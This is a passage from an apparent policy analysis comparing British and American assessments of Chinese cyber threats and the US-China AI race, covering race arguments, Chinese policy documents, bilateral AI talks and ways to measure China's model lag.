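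The critics make the stronger case about what the agencies believed, but their quotations don't fully answer the legal question. An agency can call a country's hackers a threat to power stations even if the government hasn't decided to call the country itself a threat to national security. Prosecutors thought they needed a statement that the country was a threat, and no minister or official had a strong reason to make one while the government was trying to improve relations. A parliamentary committee that investigated the case found confusion and poor communication but no coordinated effort to make it collapse.

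Parliament had already replaced the 1911 Act with the National Security Act 2023, which refers to a "foreign power" instead of an enemy, so prosecutors in newer cases don't have to prove that China is hostile in general. The political reluctance remains, and may help explain why the NCSC's headline description of China in the 2026 review uses the word "challenge", while it calls Russia a "threat". The difference could also be an accident of drafting, as the agency has called China a "threat actor" elsewhere. The milder word doesn't show that British analysts are relaxed about China, since the Cash and Berry case exposed the mistake of treating a diplomatic label as a measure of danger.

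### How British and American language differ

Any comparison has to allow for the agencies' different jobs. CISA would be a closer match for the NCSC than ODNI is, but ODNI's assessment is the one American politicians quote.

The US and UK governments both rank China at or near the top for hacking. ODNI's written assessment places China ahead of Russia, while the NCSC ranks China first for skill and Russia first for audacity, without saying which is worse overall. Geography probably explains part of the difference. Russia is fighting a war in Europe, and Horne said in November that it was making sustained attempts to get into British military networks, The Straits Times reported. American planners see a war with China over Taiwan as the most dangerous possibility.

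The US and Britain differ most in how they talk about winning. The White House and ODNI write about AI as a contest for first place. British agencies seldom do, and Keast-Butler's "narrowing window" is the main exception. Horne uses the language of conflict, but he is describing a continuing struggle with hostile states in cyberspace, where success means keeping the power grid working. Britain has no realistic prospect of leading the world in frontier models, so a British official who promised to win the AI race would sound odd. British restraint may therefore reflect the country's size more than a considered judgement that the race is unreal.

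ODNI's 2026 assessment treats AI and hacking separately, while the NCSC links them by judging that China is best placed to use AI against British infrastructure. The NCSC's public case rests much more on what China might do with AI than on how good Chinese models are. An argument that China's AI progress makes its hackers more dangerous could cite ODNI for the progress and the NCSC for the danger, but neither agency has publicly explained how one leads to the other. That link needs explaining because a hacking group could use an American model or a freely available one.

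The NCSC expects attackers to use AI mainly to improve and scale up existing methods, according to Burrows (2026) in *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. Martin reports that even state-linked hackers often got in through known flaws for which a fix was already available. The NCSC believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they control their own systems and can change them, but it warns that they will lose this advantage without investment.

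This is why British agencies ask so much of ordinary businesses. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and misuse of a valid account. The NCSC wants companies to install updates, limit who has administrator access and keep backups. These measures work about equally well against Chinese intelligence officers and teenage extortionists, so a company can follow the advice without deciding which is the greater danger. Keast-Butler called cyber security "part of the front line defense of our nation" and asked every organisation in the country to act.

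The UK government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across infrastructure and the wider economy, and £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents. An earlier trial of frontier AI on government networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. Ministers also plan to consult on making technology companies liable when their insecure products cause breaches.

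American agencies give much the same technical advice through CISA and joint advisories. But some people in the American debate also want companies to limit their dealings with China. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposals on open-weight models and chip exports, for example, depend on China being the main problem. Most of the NCSC's advice would be worth following even if China stopped hacking Britain.

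## The case that AI is a decisive contest with China

Much of American AI policy depends on the claim that whichever country leads in AI will gain a lasting economic and military advantage. British agencies seldom make this claim. Its proponents would argue roughly as follows.

AI is useful in almost every kind of work, including AI research. The country with the best models earns the most from them, spends the money on more chips and researchers, and uses its models to build stronger ones, so a lead of a few months can grow to years. By then that country has better weapons and intelligence, and can break into its rival's networks faster than the rival can repair them. The rival may eventually catch up, but too late to matter. If one country is going to hold that much power, it should be a country with courts and elections rather than one run by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

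### How the claim developed

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* (2021) set out much of this case before chatbots were widely used. Congress created the commission, whose 15 members came from technology, business, universities and national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and said it had to win the AI competition with China.

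Part of the commission's reasoning, in the chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, was that the nation with the most resilient and productive economy would be best placed to lead the world. It thought China had a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. It wanted $40 billion for federal AI research, perhaps $35 billion for chip factories, easier immigration for skilled workers, and armed forces that were "AI-ready" by 2025. But it also wrote that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon", proposed regular high-level talks with China on new technologies, and warned that abruptly cutting research and trade ties could be costly for Americans.

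Four years later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opened with the comparison that the commission had rejected, saying Americans must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". The change matters because the moon race had a finish line. The plan claimed that whoever has the "largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, but cited nothing in support. The commission had asked for a stronger government role in technology, while the White House wanted to remove regulations and build data centres faster. The plan also promised to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser and one of the plan's signatories, said the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

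In 2026 politicians described defeat in more final terms. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said in March that if China won it would "seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). On 25 June he appeared at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, with Representative Brian Mast of Florida, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Banks called the contest a "moral race" as well as an economic and military one, because he believes the CCP wants its laws to apply worldwide. Mast compared AI to the spider bite that gave Spider-Man his powers, with America as the superhero and China as the supervillain (Hudson Institute, *Securing America's AI Advantage*, 2026).

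Two days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Quaggin, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, 2026). By September he was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

Banks and Mast both said that Republicans and Democrats largely agree on these issues, which seems right about chips. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said the country could not afford to let China gain a technological edge, and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, objected to "millions more American chips" going there, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). But a senator can oppose chip sales without believing that the AI contest will settle which country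 dominates the other. Warren's remarks that day were as much about AI rigging the economy against ordinary Americans as about chip sales to China.

Politicians who share the same premise also disagree about regulation. In the opinion article *Trump sees the China threat*, Republican congressman Babin (2026) argued that the race depends on "smart policy, not government control". Yaffee (2026), in *Katie Britt*, reported that Senator Katie Britt of Alabama agreed that America must win but said safety could not be an afterthought.

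### The argument step by step

The argument begins with how widely AI can be used, and the 2021 commission is still the best source for this. The commission borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields", but thought even the comparison with electricity too modest. It pointed to advances in biology and medicine, and to rival armed forces that were already building AI into their plans. This is the least controversial part of the case, and it is compatible with several countries benefiting at once, as they did from electricity.

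The next part of the argument is that a lead brings in money that helps sustain it. The most detailed advocate is Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. It competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from many of the controls it recommends. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, says American companies have a "colossal capital advantage" from revenue and investment, which they can spend on compute. David Feith, a Hudson fellow, called compute probably the decisive factor in *AI and the American Dream* (2026), his testimony to the June Senate hearing. He cited an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips in 2026, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 from China's Huawei.

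Those figures support the claim about money and chips much better than the claim about talent. The 2021 commission called a shortage of skilled people the government's most conspicuous AI deficit, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers. Neither statement is evidence that talent moves to whichever country has the best model.

American chipmakers can argue that selling to China extends America's lead, because the revenue pays for research. When the moderator put this to Banks, he replied that the companies were already doing well. Mast said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, might well beat Huawei in China, but that China would then have all the compute it needed. He added that America doesn't sell China F-35 fighters to raise money for Lockheed Martin's research.

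Anthropic also makes the fullest case that AI research speeds itself up, an idea Mast summarised as "the better it gets, the better it gets". It argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to more efficient training methods, and that stronger models then do more of the research on their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now produce most of the code at major AI companies.

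A country's lead in AI can grow in ability or in time. Suppose American and Chinese models both double in ability every six months and China is always six months behind. The gap in ability doubles every six months, but the capability lag stays at six months. Now suppose that American models speed up American research so much that their ability doubles every four months, while China's pace stays the same. After a year, China would need another twelve months to reach the level American models had by then, instead of six. In May 2026 Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months" and hoped to extend it to between 12 and 24 months, which would require the lag to grow. Faster American research could lengthen the lag, and so could slower Chinese research, which is the purpose of the chip controls Anthropic supports.

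Feith argues most clearly that AI leadership brings military advantage. He cited Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of the 2025 war, and Ukraine's use of autonomous drones against aircraft deep inside Russia. He said that countries that master this kind of warfare "will hold enormous advantages". His footnote to that sentence quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, but the remark is not evidence that Putin was right. The two attacks are better evidence, though neither Israel nor Ukraine develops the leading general-purpose models, which suggests that armed forces can gain a lot from AI without their country being first.

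The cyber version of the argument depends more directly on having the best model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

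Calling the contest decisive assumes that the loser cannot catch up in time. Bessent makes this claim most strongly, saying there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins, but the published account of his remarks gives no evidence for it. Mast has a better argument. He said that even six days with a model like Mythos would matter, because the leader could use them to close holes in its own systems or exploit holes in the other side's. By this argument, even a temporary lead could be decisive if the leader used it to do something important and hard to reverse. Mast offered no example of a country that had done so. He also said that Mythos was out of date the moment it succeeded, which suggests that such advantages can be brief.

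The last step in the argument is moral. Jack Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder, told a House committee that AI built in authoritarian countries would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its developers wanted. Anthropic's 2026 paper gives a more specific reason, which is that dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do much of that work. The paper cites facial recognition and mass collection of biometric data in Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities have repressed ethnic minorities, and sales of similar technology to other autocrats. It also cites a US government test that used a common method of bypassing safeguards, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

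Xinjiang provides strong evidence of how the CCP uses technology at home, but for other countries, the comparison between China and America also depends on how America would use a lead. According to *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, foreign governments already worry about relying on American cloud companies. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued, as a company in a democracy can, but the dispute shows that the American government doesn't automatically accept the limits that advocates of democratic AI have in mind.

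### What the intelligence agencies assert

ODNI supports only part of this argument. Its agencies wrote in March 2026 that leadership in emerging technologies is "increasingly defining global power and influence", but their technology section goes no further towards calling AI a decisive contest with China.

| Step | ODNI's technology section, 2026 | Who goes further |
|---|---|---|
| AI is useful almost everywhere | Asserted: its impact on "all industries and domains" will grow | The 2021 commission |
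| A lead brings income and talent that extend it | Not asserted; mentions a "first-mover advantage" without explaining it | Anthropic; Feith on compute |
| AI speeds up AI research, so a lead may grow | Not asserted | Anthropic; Mast |
| A lead becomes military, intelligence and cyber advantage | Partly: AI already helps with targeting and analysis, and rivals' progress challenges US security advantages | Feith; Anthropic |
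| The loser cannot catch up in time | Not asserted | Bessent; Mast, in a weaker form |
| A Chinese lead would be worse for others | Not asserted | The 2021 commission; Clark; Banks |

The agencies may believe more than they published, but ODNI's public assessment doesn't support politicians who tell voters that the loser can never recover. The 2021 commission was also an official body, but like the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, it existed to recommend policy.

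### Three different races

At the Hudson event, the moderator asked how America would know it had won. Banks described both a "race to super intelligence" and a "global market race". Mast said the race was "indefinite" and would never end. Other officials and analysts are mainly concerned with how quickly armed forces adopt AI. Success is measured differently in each of these contests, so a country could win one while losing another.

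In a race to a threshold, the first country to build a certain kind of AI wins. The usual threshold is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The Wall Street Journal opinion article *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) predicted that the leading laboratories would have AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. The case for this kind of race depends heavily on AI speeding up its own development and on the loser having no time to respond. Banks thought the result would be "apparent to everybody" but didn't say what test would show it.

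A government that believed in a threshold would try to limit China's access to compute and protect the secrets of its own laboratories. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor America could control. Feith urged Congress to pass bills against direct chip sales, smuggling, remote use of chips through cloud services, and sales of chipmaking machines. Banks wants the Pentagon to know more about possible Chinese spies inside AI companies.

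Belief in a threshold can also be a reason to slow down, if the first country to cross it might lose control of the AI it builds. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues for delaying the most capable American models to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. According to the paper, this would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

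In a race for market share, the aim is for other countries to build on American chips, cloud services and models, so that American companies earn the income and set the standards. Such a race has no single moment of victory. Banks gave the example of President Trump's 2025 deals with Gulf states, which he said would make them rely on American AI instead of Chinese. The moderator, Michael Sobolik, worried about a repeat of 5G mobile networks, where Huawei could win customers with equipment that was good enough, cheap and quickly available. This version of the race requires export promotion, low prices, good open-weight models and customers who trust the seller. CNAS saw a tension between seeking "dominance" and asking allies to depend on American technology.

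Which country seems to be ahead depends on the measure. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that Chinese open models now handle most of the world's AI workloads, while Anthropic says that businesses adopt them less than the leading closed models. Both claims could be true if many small developers use the Chinese models heavily and large companies pay for American ones. Fedasiuk describes Washington as split between people who want to restrict or ban Chinese models in American infrastructure and software developers who rely on them.

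In a race for military adoption, the side that gets useful AI into its forces sooner gains the advantage. The Cipher Brief called an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" for war, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Anthropic disagrees, and expects that a government could field a new capability in weeks. In his January 2026 strategy, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was now riskier than moving imperfectly.

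The remedies here are clean data, faster purchasing, trained staff, and systems that still work when an enemy cuts their internet connection. The White House plan had already asked the Pentagon and ODNI to compare how far American and rival security services had adopted AI. Any finish line would depend on when a particular war began, such as one over Taiwan, and a country could be ready that year but behind a few years later.

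Mast, who described an "indefinite race," treated accepting parity with China as a form of defeat. On that view, no American lead would ever be large enough to justify relaxing the controls. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, but it wants a lead partly because it thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed while America is well ahead. Bessent similarly told reporters in May that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead.

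The versions conflict over Nvidia's H200 chip, which the Trump administration approved for export to China in December 2025. The H200 is less powerful than Nvidia's best chips but far better than anything China can make in quantity. Someone worried about a threshold would see the exports as giving China the input it most lacks. Someone concerned with market share might approve, because the sales would earn money and keep Chinese developers on American hardware. Feith argues, however, that the same chips would help Chinese companies build rival models and cloud services. Someone concerned with military adoption would ask whether the chips would reach the Chinese armed forces. Mast assumes they would, and compares chips in China to a water supply that serves both civilians and soldiers.

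By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any, partly because Beijing was steering them towards Chinese suppliers. Bessent gave his warning that "nothing else would matter" in September, after the administration he serves in had approved the sales. The approvals make more sense as a bid for market share than as a way to keep China from reaching a threshold.

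## The case against calling it a race, and Beijing's own account

Several researchers doubt that China has the same goal for AI as the United States, and the argument for a decisive contest depends on that shared goal. Others think the racing itself is the greatest danger, whoever is ahead. The Chinese government presents AI as a way to develop its economy and as a field for international cooperation.

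### Different goals

The main recent argument that the US and China have different goals appears in *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026), by Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In testimony to a House committee the next month, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), Chan conceded that the US would have the decisive advantage if everything depended on compute and on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental task a person can. But he said Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, education and government services. On a June Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), he described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled".

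Part of his explanation is that Chinese companies have less money and fewer good chips. Alibaba, one of the largest, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

Chinese developers therefore work hard to get more from each chip. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides a model into many parts and runs only a few of them for each piece of text, so a very large model takes much less computing power to run. Another method, quantization, stores the model's numbers less precisely. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts the memory needed to a quarter, though very low precision can make a model worse. American companies use both methods too, but Chan thinks efficiency is more central to Chinese research,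 "largely out of necessity".

Chinese companies also release many of their best models openly, which brings in little revenue but attracts users. Chan cited Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models. R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber official who was on the same podcast, said American companies tell him privately that they are uncomfortable running Chinese models but do it anyway because the models cost 5% as much.

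The third part of the strategy is robots, vehicles and other machines. China has the world's largest manufacturing industry and the strongest supply chain for robot parts. One Chinese company, Unitree, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Data from factories also helps. Chan expects China to innovate faster than America in this area, while America stays ahead in software.

Chan attributes this to both scarcity and government policy. If Chinese companies build cheap models because Beijing wants AI in factories, they will probably continue when chips become plentiful, but if they do it because they can't get chips, a larger supply could turn them towards the American goal of AGI. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about achieving AGI, and Chan's account suggests that scarcity explains much of Chinese companies' efficiency.

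Critics reply that China is still in a race, though a different one. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that China is seeking dominance by getting the rest of the world to use its cheap, open models. Diana Choyleva (2026) writes in *China is betting on spreading AI* that China can pursue frontier models and wide deployment together. The USCC staff paper on China's open models and factories describes a contest that will shape the balance of power "for decades". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power mainly by spreading a technology rather than inventing it. If he is right, a strategy of adoption could be just as competitive as a race to AGI.

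In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* (July 2026), Chan called AI "a contest between nations over global power and influence", but he objects to the idea of a single race with one finishing line. Edelman says that American politicians often use the race to justify policies they already wanted, while in China the idea is "more baked into the dynamic".

Civilian goals do not prevent military use. For example, software that guides delivery drones could also help military drones find targets. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and attack. He supports keeping American technology away from the Chinese armed forces and wants the United States to keep its lead in some narrow areas, such as cyber capabilities. The Brookings argument therefore casts doubt on the idea that superintelligence is the only prize, but it is a poor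 reason to dismiss the military risk.

### What the 2017 plan says about 2030

American officials often treat the State Council's AI plan of July 2017 as proof that China means to overtake the United States. The standard English version is *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy. China Justice Observer, a legal website, words the goal a little differently in its summary, *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017). The table compares both versions with ODNI's descriptions.

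| Source | China's goal for 2030 |
|---|---|
| DigiChina | AI at "world-leading levels", making China "the world's primary AI innovation center" |
| China Justice Observer | AI theory, technology and application "will generally be world-leading" |
| ODNI, 2025 | To displace the US as the most influential AI power |
| ODNI, 2026 | To "displace the U.S. as the global AI leader" |

The Chinese word translated as "primary", *zhuyao*, can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no equivalent of "a" or "the", so the phrase could also mean "a major AI innovation centre of the world". Earlier in the plan, the State Council used the same word for the world's "major developed countries", which plainly refers to several. Several countries can also be at a "world-leading" level at once.

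Other passages support the American reading. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage", a phrase ODNI used about the United States nine years later. It listed national defence among the uses of AI and called for "civil-military integration", in which civilian and military researchers share technology and resources. But the strategy and goals name no rival country. In them, the State Council also acknowledged that China lagged behind developed countries in chips, algorithms and talent, and set targets that China could meet without overtaking anyone, such as a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

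It is fair to say that China wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and quite possibly the leader. "Displace the U.S." is ODNI's inference, not a quotation from the plan. The inference is reasonable if America holds first place, and the agencies may have secret evidence for it.

The plan may also be weaker evidence of a central design than its fame suggests. One part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, an analysis by the plan's translators, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, is titled "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning". Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. To some extent the government was catching up with them.

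### Whether the Chinese state is pursuing superintelligence

In its more recent AI Plus policy, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), China's State Council asked officials to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. None of the policy's targets mentions AGI or superintelligence. A state drive for superintelligence would probably have a different emphasis, setting targets for frontier models and concentrating chips and researchers in a few laboratories.

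The known spending fits that emphasis. Robots and other AI-driven machines are a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund, according to Chan. He describes one Chinese programme as "Manhattan Project-like", but it aims to make chips in China. Edelman thinks Nvidia, Apple, Google and Amazon probably have more spare cash than the Chinese Communist Party could currently raise for AI.

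This evidence makes a large, open state drive for superintelligence unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a secret programme, which wouldn't appear in a published policy. Beijing could also change its aims fairly quickly, because chips, clusters and electricity would be just as useful for training a frontier model as for running AI in factories. The State Council wants breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025.

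The usual comparison is also slightly unfair, because it matches Chinese government policy against the ambitions of American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic pursued AGI without needing a government target, and DeepSeek doesn't need one either. The absence of a state plan is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories will try to build.

### How Beijing presents its policy

In the AI Plus policy, China's State Council called AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". The council wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and promises to help poorer countries build their own capabilities. Xi Jinping had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, which opposed exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation.

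These proposals suit China's interests. A rule against technological barriers would help China because it is under American chip controls, and it would also gain if other countries built on its strong open models. The proposals may still be sincere, and poorer countries may well benefit. But Beijing's commitment to openness will be easier to judge once it decides whether to adopt the export restrictions it has proposed for its own frontier models.

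Beijing's peaceful language isn't evidence of restraint either. The government calls AI a public good, but it also wants to use it in "maintaining and shaping national security", in the words of the same policy. US agencies published their warning about Volt Typhoon's hidden access to American infrastructure four months after Xi launched his governance initiative.

China's foreign ministry usually answers specific accusations with a general denial. In November 2026, American press reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a woman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The ministry called the accusations "groundless" and "a smear", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It had responded similarly to the NCSC's AI forecast.

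Beijing's warnings about its own future actions are more informative than its denials, because a government that makes a threat publicly will find it harder to do nothing later. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that in September 2026 China threatened "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain Chinese models.

Victor Gao, vice-president of the think tank Centre for China and Globalisation, said in September that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He also suggested that China's control of rare earths, metals that many weapons need, could limit America's military use of AI. Gao holds no government post that would let him commit China to either position, though Western readers sometimes mistake Chinese commentators for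 officials. Gao's comments still illustrate how the rivalry can look from the Chinese side, where the fear is of American dominance.

Academics aren't official spokesmen either, and some are more optimistic. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) wrote in May that the long-term prospects for cooperation with America on AI "remain promising".

### The scholarly objections to racing

Scholars have objected to the race framing for different reasons, and refuting one objection doesn't necessarily refute the others. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could be dangerous even without a real one, because it discourages cooperation. A government could accept this and speak more carefully, but it would still have to decide what to do about a rival's actual programme.

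Heather Roff's 2019 article *The frame problem* disputed the word "arms". She argued that AI is a general technology with mostly civilian uses, so it makes little sense to treat all competition over it as a competition in weapons. This is a good objection to calling a contest between chatbot companies an arms race, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that armed forces are competing to build autonomous drones.

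In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, found that armed forces spent far too little on AI to fit the usual definition of an arms race. He still worried that they might rush unsafe systems into service for fear of falling behind. His spending evidence is now several years old, but the worry doesn't depend on it, since even a small programme can field a badly tested weapon.

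In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. He argued that there was little evidence that China was racing America to superintelligence, and that American leaders were therefore justifying their own haste with a race that only America might be running. China's published policies support his view of the state's aims, but they are less useful for judging the aims of private laboratories.

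More recently, Liu and Widder (2026) made similar points in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*. They object that people are so preoccupied with who is winning that they don't ask basic questions. They compare the American reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 with the alarm over Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957.

### Racing as the main danger

The strongest argument that racing is the main danger doesn't require either country to be aggressive. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster with their next model, and three more months of testing would halve that chance. If both release early, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. If both wait, it falls to just under 10%. If only one waits, it is 14.5%, and the developer that waited gives its rival a three-month lead while still facing the full 10% risk from the rival's model. Neither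 developer wants to wait alone, even though both would be safer if they both waited.

Analysts told CBS News in September 2026 that they feared the US and China could drive humanity "off a cliff". They called on the two countries to overcome their mutual distrust before it was too late (*U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*).

Edelman is more worried about an accidental war. An air-defence system that relies partly on AI could shoot down an aircraft, for example, and neither government might be able to explain quickly what happened. Commanders would have less time to decide and to talk to each other than in past crises, and might trust the machine because it seemed cleverer than them. He cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Edelman wants long, difficult talks like those Washington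 held with Moscow for decades to prevent a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and carrying out serious cyberattacks by itself. Chan suggests common safety protocols and a channel for sharing information about suspicious use, because a criminal or terrorist could divide a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company saw enough of it to become suspicious.

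The main difficulty with any such agreement is checking compliance. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show how long a laboratory tested a model or whether a weapon's software still requires a person's approval. A government that kept its promise would have to worry that the other had not. Supporters of an American lead, including Anthropic, propose a different solution to the problem in the example, which is for America to get far enough ahead that its companies could wait without being overtaken, even if China had not agreed to do the same. This would work only if China fell well behind and stayed there, and it would not reduce the risk from China's own models.

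Sharing information is easier to agree on because it requires less trust. A warning about a dangerous incident can help both countries even if each keeps developing AI as fast as it can.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks have so far focused on this easier kind of agreement. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026.

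At the Beijing summit in May, both governments endorsed a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared their official accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that they meant different things by it. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang judged the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

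At the September summit in Washington, the two governments went further and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence", and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. American negotiators had kept chip export controls out of their proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

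Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) pointed out that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down. It therefore wouldn't solve the problem of the two developers, although better tests might reduce the risk from each.

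After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and, elsewhere, only "major" military actions. Ship defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

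China's official account, issued by the state news agency Xinhua, is vaguer still. Xiong (2026) reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. Xinhua may have left the agreement out, or Bessent may have made a shared sentiment sound more definite than it was.

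In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the competition wouldn't affect the military agreement. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

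## How far behind the United States Chinese AI is

By late 2026, the best Chinese models were about three to seven months behind the best publicly available American models. The lag was mostly shorter on tests of general ability and often longer on tests of hacking skill. China is much further behind in computing power, and the US government uses export controls to keep it behind.

### Two ways to measure the lag

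The most common method is date matching. A researcher takes a new Chinese model's score, finds the first American model that scored at least as high, and counts the time between the two releases. The online analysis *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) writes the lag as D − T, where D is the new model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached its score. If a Chinese model released on 1 September scores 150, and an American model first reached 150 on 1 May, the lag is four months.

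Another method estimates the lag by dividing the score gap by the yearly rise in the best score. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into a single scale, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. At that rate, a Chinese model that is 3.5 points behind is three months behind (3.5 ÷ 14 = 0.25 years). The estimate depends heavily on the rate. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate the same gap would be seven months.

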